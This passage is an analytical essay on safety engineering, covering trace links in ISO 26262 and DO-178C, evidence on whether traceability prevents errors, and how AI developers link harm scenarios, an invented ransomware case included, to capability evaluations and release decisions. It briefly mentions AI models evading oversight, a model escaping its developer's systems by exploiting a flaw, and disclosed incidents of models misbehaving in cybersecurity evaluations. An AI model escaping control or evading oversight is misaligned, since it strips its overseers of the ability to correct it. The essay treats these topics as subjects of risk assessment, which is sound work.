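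The assumption is sensible for ordinary brakes, because the driver decides when to stop and the brakes should respond. But an automatic braking system might detect an overhead sign, classify it as an obstacle exactly as its designers specified, and stop the car on the motorway. The lorry behind would face the same danger as in HE1, although every component had met its requirements. Carmakers use a companion standard, ISO 21448, for hazards of this kind.

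In *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) work through a hypothetical case in which an automated car passes a row of parked vehicles while a pedestrian hidden between two of them is about to step out. Nothing has failed, but the car is going too fast to stop in time because nobody specified that hidden areas might contain people.

They suggest writing the safety goal in terms of behaviour, such as preventing collisions with vulnerable road users, without specifying a cause at first. Engineers can then look for electronic faults, limited sensors, weaknesses in AI components and gaps in the specification under the same goal. This seems a better starting point than a list of malfunctions, though it still depends on someone thinking of the hidden pedestrian case. ISO/PAS 8800, a newer document on AI in road vehicles, takes system-level requirements as given, so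 it does not remove that dependence.

### Where the links run out

Nolte and Maurer point to two clauses in the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 that require engineers to trace hardware and software safety requirements to the corresponding designs. They found much less about traceability in the early stages of development. The general systems engineering standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, requires traceability records for every process it defines, but the automotive standards rarely address links back to what people need from the vehicle. ISO 26262 mainly covers needs already expressed in laws and other standards.

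Nolte and Maurer think the missing links were understandable when carmakers mainly had to satisfy customers, whom they knew well, and a driver stayed in control. An automated car also affects pedestrians and other people who never chose to buy it, so the missing links matter more.

Nolte and colleagues report that engineers still struggle to turn a safety measure for a whole automated vehicle into pass-or-fail criteria for its tests, whether or not the vehicle uses AI. For example, "fewer collisions than human drivers" is a reasonable aim, but testers can't work out from it how late a camera may detect a cyclist.

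Even a complete chain can lose information. SW1 inherits level D, which can come from only one set of ratings, but level C could mean a deadly event in a less common situation or a survivable event in an everyday one. *Risk Management Core* (2023) similarly criticizes ISO 26262 for leaving risk implicit in its ratings and levels. An engineer who wants to know why a requirement has level C must follow the links back to the original S, E and C ratings.

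### The closest practice in AI

The closest AI practice is developers' work with specialists on harm scenarios before they set capability thresholds. They consider how bad the harm would be, who might attempt it and what would stop them. The first stage of the Frontier Model Forum's "if-then" structure also resembles rating an item without its safety mechanisms, because it covers what the model could enable without safeguards.

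Severity carries over most easily, although the car scale is too short. S3 covers both one death and a thousand.

Exposure is much harder to estimate for misuse. How often a car is driven on a motorway doesn't depend on whether its brakes are faulty, so engineers can count how often the situation occurs and treat the fault separately. But a person who wants to build a weapon chooses the model, the moment and the target. Past frequency is also a poor guide, because attempts at mass killing are rare and a more capable model may change who tries. The car table would also rate such rare events too low. With E1, even S3 and C3 add up to only 7, which is level A.

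For a car, controllability concerns people at the scene, who have seconds to react. Researchers can put ordinary drivers on a test track, trigger a mild fault and count how many cope. If a chatbot helps somebody plan a biological attack, the people who might still stop it include a supplier who refuses an order, a suspicious colleague and a doctor who recognises the first case. They may have weeks to act, but they may not know about the plan, and the attacker is trying to avoid them. Researchers cannot run a realistic trial of that whole sequence.

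A developer can still record separate estimates of exposure and controllability, with reasons for each. Someone who knows how suppliers screen orders could then challenge the controllability estimate without first having to separate it from the exposure estimate.

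## What is known about whether trace links prevent errors

DO-178C and ISO 26262 require trace links, but few researchers have tested whether links prevent errors. The best evidence is one experiment on software maintenance, which covers only part of what engineers expect links to do.

### The maintenance experiment

Patrick Mäder and Alexander Egyed gave 71 people real maintenance tasks on two programs that other teams had written. Half of the tasks came with trace links. *The benefits of traceability during software implementation* (Mäder, 2015) reports that people with links finished a task 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions.

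itemis' *Benefits from requirements traceability when maintaining software systems*, a software vendor's blog post about the experiment, gives more detail. One program was a project scheduler and the other was iTrust, a web application for medical records. There were eight different tasks, including genuine bug reports, and participants completed 461 tasks in total. The links appeared in a separate window, and clicking on one opened the relevant file and highlighted the linked code.

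| | Without links | With links |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 889 seconds | 678 seconds |
| Correct solutions | 50% | 74% |

These effects are large, and the study's design provides good evidence that the links caused them. Mäder and Egyed decided which tasks came with links, so careful people choosing to use links can't explain the result.

But participants received ready-made trace links and used them to find the code they needed to change. Nobody asked them to look for missing requirements.

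In a later, less encouraging experiment, *Effects of Explicit Feature Traceability on Program Comprehension*, Krüger, Çalıklı and colleagues (2019) gave 49 professional developers six tasks on a Java file of about 400 lines. One group got plain code, another got the same code with comments marking where each feature began and ended, and a third got code with each feature in its own class. The researchers had expected both kinds of marking to speed up the work, but neither saved a significant amount of time. The comments seemed to help developers understand the features, while splitting the code into classes may have made bugs harder to find.

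The two experiments are not directly comparable, because marking features in code differs from linking code to requirements. A 400-line file also takes little time to search, so there was less time to save. With about 16 people in each group, Krüger and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate effect. Their participants thought both techniques were helpful, including the one that may have hampered them. This is a reason to discount the itemis report that all but two of the participants in the maintenance experiment felt the links had helped.

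### Defect rates in open-source projects

Patrick Rempel and Mäder looked for the same benefit in real projects. They compared the completeness of each component's trace links with its number of defects in 24 medium-sized and large open-source projects. Components with more complete links had fewer defects, and the relationship was statistically significant.

Describing an earlier study of this kind, Mäder writes that traceability "significantly affects the defect rate". The study's design cannot support that causal claim, because nobody assigned links to some components and withheld them from others. Developers who record every link may also write more careful tests, and simple components may be easier both to link and to get right. Causation could also run the other way, if a component full of bugs gets rushed fixes that nobody has time to link.

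The result fits the maintenance experiment, because if links help people make correct changes, components with better links should accumulate fewer defects. But the open-source data cannot show how much of the difference is due to the links, and a company that required its least careful team to fill in a trace matrix might see no improvement.

### What auditors find

Medical device manufacturers must submit traceability information when they seek approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Strategic Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects* (Mäder, Jones and colleagues, 2013) evaluated ten submissions and found that this information was often weak enough to cast doubt on the product.

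*Continuous Assessment of Software Traceability* (Rempel, 2016) reports that all ten manufacturers had tried to follow the FDA's guidance, but almost all the submissions had serious deficiencies. Some links were redundant and others were missing, sometimes including every link between two kinds of document. Other links were at the wrong level of detail, which made it very hard to tell why they existed. Ten submissions is a small sample, but these manufacturers knew that a regulator would read their links, so projects without a regulator probably do worse.

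Rempel, Mäder and two colleagues also compared the trace links in seven safety-critical software systems with the guidelines that applied to each system. None fully conformed.

Missing links can also prevent people from investigating a problem. *When Traceability Goes Awry* (2022) describes how researchers from the Blekinge Institute of Technology set out to study software quality at a large telecommunications company, but had to abandon their planned solution because the company had no links between its requirements and its test cases.

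### Links made after the fact

These audits support the common complaint that trace links are paperwork. Rempel writes that projects rarely plan their links and often add them as an afterthought. A link recorded after the code is finished cannot have stopped the programmer from misreading the requirement.

Late links can also hide problems. Someone who fills in a matrix the week before an audit has a strong incentive to find a parent for every piece of code. In the ground-spoiler example, they might link the mechanics' inspection command to SR2, because both involve raising the spoilers. The command would no longer show up as an orphan, so the safety assessors would never hear about it.

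Late links can still be useful if people make them honestly. An engineer who discovers before release that a requirement has no test can still write one. Someone fixing a bug five years later also benefits from an accurate link, whenever it was made, which is the kind of benefit Mäder and Egyed measured. But this holds only if engineers are free to leave a cell empty and report it.

Another response is to record links during the work. *ReqToCode* (2026) proposes building them into the code. Arief and colleagues built a tool that creates them as developers write and run tests, and have used it to check every change to the tool's own main version against its requirements. They could not show that this catches real defects, because the project's history contains no change that the check blocked or reversed.

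### What links cost

Researchers have measured the benefits of trace links better than the effort they require. In *Effort and Quality of Recovering Requirements-to-Code Traces*, Grünbacher, Graf and Egyed (2010) had 100 people recover links by hand for two open-source programs. They noted that surprisingly little was known about how people do this.

The version of iTrust that researchers use to test link recovery has 131 requirements, written as short use cases, and 226 code files, which makes 29,606 possible pairs. At one minute per pair, checking them all would take about 490 hours. Engineers who know the code could skip most pairs, but they would also have to update the links whenever the code changed.

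In the maintenance experiment, links saved 211 seconds per task. A team that spent 100 hours on its links would need about 1,700 such tasks to recover the time. Correctness is therefore the main reason to use links in safety-critical work. Participants with links solved 24 more tasks correctly out of every 100, and a wrong change to braking software can do far more harm than the loss of a few minutes of an engineer's time.

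Changing a product that regulators have approved is also expensive. Rempel describes the "Big Freeze", in which companies avoid changing certified software because of the cost of assessment and certification. Trace links account for only part of that cost, and good links could reduce it by showing which tests a change affects.

### Recovering links with language models

Language models could greatly reduce the work of creating trace links by reading requirements and code and proposing the connections. Researchers measure the results by recall, the share of true links that the model finds, and precision, the share of its proposed links that are true.

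Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches*, tested several methods for linking requirements to code on three programs, using a version of GPT-5 from August 2025. An older approach searches for the 20 files most similar to a requirement and then asks the model about each one, so it can't recover a link to a file that the search missed. The newer methods give the model all the code at once.

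For iTrust, which has 286 known links, the results were:

| Method | Links proposed | True | False | True links missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search first, then ask the model | 441 | 137 | 304 | 149 |
| All the code, with neutral instructions | 610 | 184 | 426 | 102 |
| All the code, with instructions to prefer false links to missed ones | 2,119 | 245 | 1,874 | 41 |
| As above, but two model instances debate and a third decides | 1,513 | 227 | 1,286 | 59 |

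Across the three programs, the third method had the highest recall, at 80.9%, but its precision was only 17.8%. The debate method had 71.0% recall and 24.5% precision. Banerjee and colleagues argue that high recall is worth the extra checking, because a link that the model misses may stay undiscovered. For iTrust, an engineer would have to check 2,119 proposed links instead of 29,606 pairs. Checking the proposals would take about 35 hours at one minute each, and only about one in nine was correct.

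Some of the links the model missed are easy to explain. For example, one requirement in a tourism program is that visitors can leave feedback about a site. A file that helps implement it contains no words such as "feedback", "visit" or "comment", so the model had little evidence of a link.

Other studies found a different balance of errors. *Evaluating the Use of LLMs for Documentation to Code Traceability* (2025) found high precision but recall between 47% and 75% when models linked documentation to code. The models also produced "phantom" links to code outside the files they were given. Newer models may well improve on all of these results.

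Published scores can also be too optimistic. Alturayeif, Ahmad and Hassine (2026) point out in *TraceLLM* that one earlier study reported 85% recall on the same data its researchers had used to refine their prompts. Alturayeif and colleagues kept separate data for the final test, and they suggest treating recovered links as candidates for human review.

*Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (2026) gives no recall figure for linking project goals and reported issues to online discussions, because nobody had a complete list of the true links. A company with no existing links would also lack such a list. It could check the proposed links and count the false ones, but it would not know how many true links the model had missed.

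Even a perfect recovery tool would show only which code matches which requirement, not whether a programmer worked from the requirement. A tool instructed to prefer false links might be as likely as a hurried engineer to link the mechanics' spoiler command to a parent requirement.

### Aviation's safety record

Supporters of DO-178 can point to far more experience than any experiment provides. Specialists in software certification, including John Rushby of SRI International, have noted that investigators have not blamed fatal airliner crashes on software that failed to meet its requirements. That record is impressive given how many hours airliners fly.

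In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor, much as its designers had specified. Those crashes do not count against aviation software's safety record if that record covers only software that departed from its requirements. There have also been close calls. In 2005, a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 pitched up unexpectedly near Perth because a software error let a computer use data from an accelerometer that had failed years earlier. The crew landed safely.

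The safety record of airliners is good evidence that the whole system of building and operating them keeps coding errors from causing crashes. It is much weaker evidence for the effect of trace links, because links are only one part of that system. DO-178C also requires reviews, tests and independent checks. Aircraft have backup systems and trained crews, manufacturers reuse designs with long service histories, and investigators' findings lead to changes across fleets. Any of these could prevent a crash that a missing link would otherwise have allowed.

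There is also no good comparison group. Nearly all modern airliners use software developed under DO-178 or something equivalent, so nobody can compare them with a similar fleet whose makers kept no links. Comparing software levels doesn't help either, because Level C has 36 more objectives than Level D and Level C software does more dangerous jobs. Holloway and Graydon found that the standard usually doesn't explain why its objectives are sufficient, so it gives no basis for estimating how much each objective contributes to preventing errors.

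Trace links probably contribute to aviation's results. Without them, reviewers would struggle to find untested requirements or unexplained code, and several of the other checks would be harder. But a company in another industry that copied only the trace matrix should not expect the same results.

### AI capability assessments

No study found so far measures whether traceability improves AI capability assessments. The maintenance experiment gives a modest reason to expect some benefit, because a developer who revises a harm scenario has to find the affected evaluation tasks, much as a programmer has to find the code affected by a new requirement.

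Researchers could test fairly cheaply whether trace links help assessors catch errors. They could give two groups of assessors the same harm scenarios, evaluation tasks and results, but only one group the links between them. They could remove all the tasks for a few scenarios beforehand, then count how many of these forward gaps each group found and how long it took. They could also change one scenario and see which group correctly identified the results that no longer applied.

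## Linking an AI harm scenario to evaluation tasks and decisions

An experiment like that would need a set of trace links from harm scenarios to decisions, and AI developers have no standard format for such a set. The invented example below shows one possible format. In its harm scenario, a criminal group with no technical training uses a general-purpose model to break into a small firm's network, lock its files and demand payment.

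### From scenario to decision

The specialists who write the scenario divide it into steps: find a way in, spread from one computer to the rest of the network, lock the files, and collect the payment. They then ask which step the model would change most. Suppose they conclude that untrained groups often find a way in already, but get stuck afterwards because every network is different and they don't know what to do when something fails. The developer would then concentrate on how well the model could help such groups spread through the network.

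| Item | Content | Traces back to |
|---|---|---|
| Harm scenario HS1 | An untrained group uses the model to break into a small firm's network, lock its files and demand payment | Past cases, specialists' advice |
| Bottleneck BN1 | Spreading from one computer to the rest of the network | HS1 |
| Capability claim CC1 | The model can guide an untrained person through BN1 | BN1 |
| Capability threshold CT1 | Untrained people with the model do as well as apprentice security testers without it | CC1 |
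| Evaluation task ET1 | Starting from one computer, take over a simulated office network and lock its files | CT1 |
| Test conditions | 80 untrained people, half with the model and half with only a search engine. Two days each. A version of the model that does not refuse | ET1, HS1 |
| Result | 20% succeed with the model and 5% without. In a separate group of 20 apprentices, 40% succeed | ET1 and its conditions |
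| Decision | Release without extra safeguards against HS1 | Result, CT1 |

The test conditions have their own row because the same task can support different claims under different conditions. If the developer had recruited security professionals, the result would provide little evidence about HS1.

Companies can easily make different assumptions about the attacker. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) warns that two labs may appear to measure the same risk while starting from different threats. For example, another developer might assume that the group includes one competent programmer. Spreading through the network might then no longer be the bottleneck, and that developer's test result would not be comparable with the 20% here. The paper proposes that developers describe attackers in a common format, even if they disagree about which attackers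 matter.

The table also has weak points that a check for complete links would not reveal. With groups this small, chance could plausibly explain the gap between 20% and 40%, so the model may be closer to the threshold than it looks. If the specialists chose the wrong bottleneck, everything below BN1 addresses the wrong bottleneck too, so the record should include their reasons for choosing it.

### A matrix of steps and tasks

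The developer has three other tests. In one, office workers who have agreed to take part receive misleading messages that the model wrote. Another is a set of security puzzles that the model solves alone, and the last is a computer science exam. A matrix shows which steps each test covers:

| Step in HS1 | Message test | Office exercise (ET1) | Security puzzles | Computer science exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
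| Find a way in | Measured | | | |
| Spread through the network | | Measured | Judged | |
| Lock the files | | Measured | | |
| Collect the payment | | | | |

"Measured" means that the test includes a version of the step. "Judged" means that specialists believe the score predicts success at the step, but nobody has checked whether it does.

The empty row is a forward gap, meaning that a model might help a group negotiate in a language its members don't speak and no test would detect this. The developer can either write a test or record why it thinks the model would make little difference.

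The empty column represents an orphan benchmark, an exam the developer runs because its competitors report their scores on it. Unlike the mechanics' spoiler command, an orphan test can't create a new hazard. But if the developer publishes the exam score under "cybersecurity", readers may think it is evidence about the scenario.

Only judgement supports the link from the puzzles to spreading through the network. The developer may also rely on this link the most in practice, because it can run the puzzles on every new version of the model, while the office exercise takes 80 people and several weeks. The developer could test this link by giving both tasks to the same people and checking whether those who do well on the puzzles also do well in the simulated office.

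### How a safety case derives its tasks

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out a similar chain for cyberattacks. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The template uses an inability argument, which claims that even without safeguards the model could not do enough harm to make the risk unacceptable.

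The safety case begins with the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and divides that risk into conventional and novel attacks. The developer can't write evaluation tasks for attacks nobody has thought of, so for novel attacks it relies on monitoring after release and a plan to take the model offline. For conventional attacks, the developer writes risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, the model helps a technical non-expert find and exploit security flaws in critical national infrastructure as effectively as a "cybersecurity apprentice".

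There are too many combinations to test, so Goemans and colleagues suggest that the developer test at least the "easiest" ones, which need the least sophisticated abilities. If the model can't help with those, it probably can't help with harder attacks either. This saves a lot of work, but it assumes that what is hard for people is also hard for models. A model could be poor at guiding a confused beginner but excellent at searching a million lines of code for a flaw.

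The next step is to choose proxy tasks, which the developer can run and whose scores should track the ability in the risk model. Goemans and colleagues divide their example into finding flaws and exploiting them, and use a set of capture-the-flag challenges for each. In each challenge, the model must find a piece of text hidden in a target system, so a computer can mark the answer.

To set the thresholds, evaluators need to know how non-experts and apprentices would score with only an internet search. The best way to find out is to test some, although volunteers may lack a real attacker's motivation. The developer then chooses how to run the tasks, for example by having people use the model through a chat window or by letting the model work by itself with software tools. The second method is relevant because a skilled attacker could build an automated system more capable than the attacker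 and a chatbot together. The chain ends with a narrow claim that evidence can confirm or refute, such as that the model scored no higher than apprentices on the flaw-finding tasks.

Goemans and colleagues attach a "side-claim" to each step in the argument, stating what must be true for the step to be valid. For example, a low puzzle score is evidence about infrastructure only if the puzzles represent the real work well enough. Side-claims resemble the written explanations that Verocel adds to its trace links. Goemans and colleagues also list "defeaters", reasons a claim might fail. One is that evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the model does badly.

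Some side-claims have no supporting evidence, including the claim that the developer has identified every important reason why a test might understate the model's ability. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this, and consider uncertainty about completeness perhaps the core challenge for such safety cases.

### Why a capability score is not a risk

In the small-firm example, the 20% result describes what people did in a simulated office. It does not measure how many groups will try an attack or how much the firms will lose. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) that capability scores are inputs to a risk model, which should output the likelihood and severity of harm. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, makes the same distinction. Actual harm also depends on where the model runs, what the user intends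 and whether filters block its answers.

Some invented figures show how much this matters:

| | Without the model | With the model | With the model and three times as many groups | With the model and half as many firms paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that try | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Find a way in | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Take over the network and lock the files | 5% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
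| Collect the payment | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| **Successful attacks** | **5** | **20** | **60** | **10** |

The capability score is the same in the last three columns, but the number of successful attacks ranges from 10 to 60.

The table also casts doubt on the decision to release the model without extra safeguards. The result stayed below CT1 because untrained people with the model did worse than apprentices. But successful attacks quadruple even if the number of groups attempting them stays the same. A threshold based on the attacker's skill can miss a large increase in harm, and Goemans and colleagues say that future work should also cover larger and more frequent attacks. A developer therefore needs at least a rough risk model before it sets the threshold.

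Multiplying the percentages treats the steps as independent, which they probably aren't. A firm careless enough to let attackers in may also have weak internal defences. Touzet and colleagues note that published work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook such dependencies. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked events in which the probability of each event depends on those that lead to it. Developers would feed benchmark results into the relevant points of the diagram, but someone would still have to decide how much a better puzzle score raises the probability of a real break-in.

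Goemans and colleagues use a qualitative risk threshold because linking test scores to a numerical one would suggest more rigour than current methods allow. This is a fair objection, especially for attacks too rare for useful counts, but rough figures can help a developer decide what to investigate. In this example, the number of groups that attempt an attack matters as much as the capability score, and the developer's tests don't measure that number.

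### What developers publish

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria. Only Meta and xAI had published concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways. xAI divided the making of a biological or chemical weapon into five steps. Meta linked one feared outcome, the automated takeover of a well-protected company network, to a scenario and an example of an ability that would enable it. That ability was solving complex capture-the-flag challenges as reliably as a professional.

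The later links were also weak. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for numerical capability thresholds, and many used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". No company scored above 50% for showing that the safeguards it required at each threshold would keep the remaining risk acceptable.

These scores cover only what companies wrote in their frameworks, so a company could score badly and still publish detailed tests elsewhere. The reviewers work at SaferAI, as do most of Touzet's co-authors, so the two papers are not independent support for more risk modelling.

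Some newer documents have clearer links. In the biology part of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a reader can follow most of the chain. The "High" threshold concerns models that give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI's hypothesis is that a main bottleneck is laboratory skill, especially troubleshooting and know-how that people rarely write down. It uses four tests of that skill, each with an "indicative" cut-off:

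| Test | Cut-off | Score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Fixing errors in published lab procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Unwritten know-how and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Fixing errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct so that it doesn't mistake the model's unwillingness for inability. For the third test in the table, this choice determines whether the model crosses the cut-off. With three of four results above their cut-offs, OpenAI took the precaution of treating the model as High, but a reader can't tell whether two results above would have been enough.

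The link between the threshold and the cut-offs depends partly on judgement. The threshold is about helping novices, but three of the cut-offs come from the 80th percentile of small groups of 12 to 36 experts. A model that answers as well as an expert may still be a poor teacher for a beginner in a laboratory. OpenAI also draws on studies of people working in laboratories, and it says further studies could change its conclusion.

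For cyberattacks, a model can reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. OpenAI reports scores on six automated benchmarks but gives no cut-offs for them. Its experts also had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system, without giving it any ideas. Astra broke into a test version of the browser after 29 hours and adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It gained higher privileges on the operating system within 12 hours.

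These tests match the threshold's wording so closely that they rely little on proxies. But Irregular, an outside testing company, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets in its own tests, and OpenAI still had to judge whether the evidence as a whole met the threshold. OpenAI decided that it did. The resulting decision is easy to trace because OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that it would initially limit advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers.

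OpenAI has also retired its own capture-the-flag tests because they had become saturated, meaning models score too close to the maximum for the tests to tell them apart. A developer using Goemans and colleagues' template today would need harder tasks, and could no longer argue that a model like Astra lacks the ability.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, leaves more of the chain open until after testing. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets four thresholds, covering known types of chemical and biological weapons, new types of these weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic says it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed them. Instead, it promises a Risk Report every three to six months that documents its threat models, evidence and safeguards, and analyses the remaining risk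 from each threat. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decisions in most cases.

This lets Anthropic replace tests as models improve. The drawback is that people who already know the score can decide what to compare it with. Trace links made just before an audit have a similar problem. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post about the August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic formalised its threat model for misalignment more fully than those for automated research and for chemical and biological weapons.

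None of the policy's four thresholds is specifically about cyberattacks, although Anthropic runs many cyber tests and acts on cyber risk. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic describes classifiers that detect cyber use of Fable 5 and switch the user to an older model. In a trace matrix for this policy alone, the cyber tests would be orphans. Like NASA's orphans, they can still be necessary, and Anthropic's separate compliance framework may supply the missing source.

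### What public benchmarks cover

Developers designed or commissioned many of these tests themselves. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) asked how much evidence well-known public benchmarks provide about severe risks. They took 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, including general-knowledge exams and a test of social bias. They then used an AI model to label each question with the capabilities and tendencies it tests, using the list in the Code of Practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act.

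| Capability or tendency | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate, or state false information as fact | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying, improving or modifying itself | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

The zeros are forward gaps in areas central to scenarios where people lose control of an AI system. Some of the filled cells also provide only weak evidence about these scenarios. Prandi and colleagues grouped 844 questions under "loss of control", but 813 of these are labeled "misalignment with human intent", and most of those ask about ethical theories from philosophy exams. Correct answers to such questions are little evidence that a model would obey an instruction to shut down.

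The study covers only six public benchmarks and no private developer tests, so these results do not show that developers fail to test for loss of control. It also leaves out coding benchmarks, which could be relevant to cyberattacks and AI research. OpenAI's card for Astra, published a year later, includes five tests related to AI self-improvement. In one, the model must fix real bugs in research experiments.

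The AI judge is another limit. It agreed well with human experts on a sample of 597 questions (0.75 for capabilities, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But if only 31 of the 194,955 questions concern cyberattacks, the sample probably contained none of them. The agreement score is therefore almost no evidence of whether the judge recognises such questions. The zeros are still believable, because general-knowledge exams and bias tests are unlikely to test whether a model can evade oversight.

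### One task, several scenarios

Prandi and colleagues count the same 1,353 questions about "lawlessness" towards both cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. Engineers also commonly use one test for several requirements, but each link needs its own justification.

A task in which the model looks for flaws in software could serve the small-firm scenario, a government's attack on a power grid, and a model's escape from its developer's own systems, but a single cut-off could not suit all three. Finding 30% of the flaws might be plenty against a small firm that rarely updates its software. A government already has experts, so the important measure would be how much time the model saves them. A model trying to break out might need only one flaw in the right place, so the developer would also need to know whether the model would try.

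Tests for one scenario can produce evidence about another. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. A developer that recorded those incidents only as evidence about cyberattacks could have missed their relevance to alignment.

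A score below the cut-off doesn't rule out any of the linked scenarios. In the small-firm example, the model could fail to help anyone take over the simulated office and still help more groups find a way in or collect payments. The reason for a low score also matters because, as Touzet and colleagues point out, performance on one benchmark probably reflects several capabilities. A model might fail the security puzzles because it loses track of long files, and an attacker with better software tools could remove that obstacle without making the model any better at security.

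A score above the cut-off doesn't show that harm will follow either, because the group still has to get in and collect the payment. But it can be enough reason to add safeguards, as with OpenAI's precautionary rating for biology. To drop safeguards against HS1, the developer would need evidence about every step where the model might help, and it has no test for collecting the payment.

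## Three levels of test scenario, from driving to AI evaluation

The simulated office in the criminal-group example is a single network, but the harm scenario covers thousands of small firms, so the developer has to judge how far one result applies to the rest. Engineers who test automated cars face the same problem with roads. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) argued that proving a highly automated car safe by driving long distances would cost too much. It proposed that engineers instead vary the driving scenarios deliberately and record how they derived each one.

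### From words to numbers

Experts who analyse hazards discuss scenarios in ordinary language, but a simulator needs exact values. Menzel and colleagues therefore describe the same scenario at three levels. Their example is a car following a truck (the numbers below are invented):

| Level | What it contains | Example | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional scenario | A description in words | A car follows a truck in the right lane of a two-lane motorway, in a curve | Hazard analysis |
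| Logical scenario | A range for each parameter | Lane width 3.25 to 3.75 m, curve radius 500 to 2,000 m, car 10 to 150 m behind the truck | Technical requirements |
| Concrete scenario | One value for each parameter | Lane width 3.5 m, curve radius 900 m, car 60 m behind the truck | Tests |

Engineers get from words to ranges by turning each term into parameters or rules. If a car "follows" a truck, for instance, the truck must be further along the lane than the car. Engineers can also link ranges that depend on each other, such as lane width and curve radius, and add how often each value occurs on real roads.

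A concrete scenario becomes a test only when someone specifies what the car should do. ISO 26262 requires every test specification to have a unique identifier and a reference to the item it checks. If engineers also link the three levels of scenario, they can trace a failed test back to the hazard analysis.

PEGASUS, a research project funded by Germany's economics ministry, used the same three levels to test automated driving on motorways. Its researchers also sorted the contents of a scenario into six layers: the road, fixed equipment such as signs, temporary changes such as roadworks, road users, the weather, and digital information.

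### A million cut-ins

Suppose the functional scenario is "another car cuts in ahead of the automated car on a motorway". A simple logical scenario could have six parameters: the speed of each car, the gap between them, how long the lane change takes, how hard the other car then brakes, and how much grip the road offers. With ten values for each parameter, there are a million concrete scenarios. At five minutes each on a test track, they would take nine and a half years of non-stop testing.

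Most of these cases are easy, and arithmetic shows where the hard ones are. Suppose the automated car is travelling 30 km/h faster than the other car, which holds a steady speed. If the automated car takes half a second to react, it closes 4.2 metres of the gap before it starts to brake. To avoid a crash, it then needs to brake at about 0.8 m/s² if the initial gap was 50 metres, or about 6 m/s² if it was 10 metres. If the car can brake at up to 8 m/s² on a dry road and 5 m/s² on a wet one, it can avoid a crash after a 10-metre cut-in only when the road is dry. The smallest gap at which it can avoid a crash is about 8.5 metres in the dry and 11.1 metres in the wet.

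One way to choose test cases is to record cut-ins in real traffic and draw from them, so that common cases come up often. This helps to estimate how often the car would crash in ordinary driving, but it tends to miss rare failures. If 100 of the million cases end in a crash and all cases are equally likely, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including a crash.

Pairwise testing covers every combination of values for any two parameters. For example, at least one test must combine the shortest gap with the wettest road. Each pair of parameters has 100 combinations, so testers need at least 100 tests. About 120 are enough for all 15 pairs, because each test covers one combination from every pair. This is far fewer than they would need to test every combination of all the parameters, but a crash may depend on three things, such as a short gap, a wet road and a large difference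 in speed. Those 120 tests can include at most 12% of the possible three-way combinations.

Another approach is to search for the worst case. A program starts with an easy cut-in, changes some values, and keeps the changes that bring the cars closer together. This can quickly find the boundary between safe and unsafe cases, but it may converge on one dangerous region and miss another. It also does not measure how often such cases occur, and it may find some that no driver could survive, such as a two-metre gap on ice.

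"Coverage" therefore means different things for different methods. A team that tests every pair of values can truthfully report 100% pairwise coverage after running about 0.01% of the million cases. Menzel and colleagues wrote that combining representative and boundary values produces tests systematically but gives no way to determine meaningful coverage.

All these measures also depend on the list of parameters. If the engineers forgot that low sun can blind a camera, even running all one million cases would leave that danger untested. Adding the sun's height as a seventh parameter with ten values would bring the total to ten million cases.

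### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, deals with this problem by dividing scenarios according to whether engineers know about them and whether the car behaves safely in them:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A cut-in 50 metres ahead on a dry road | A cut-in 10 metres ahead on a wet road |
| **Unknown** | Ordinary situations that nobody has listed | Dangerous situations that nobody has listed |

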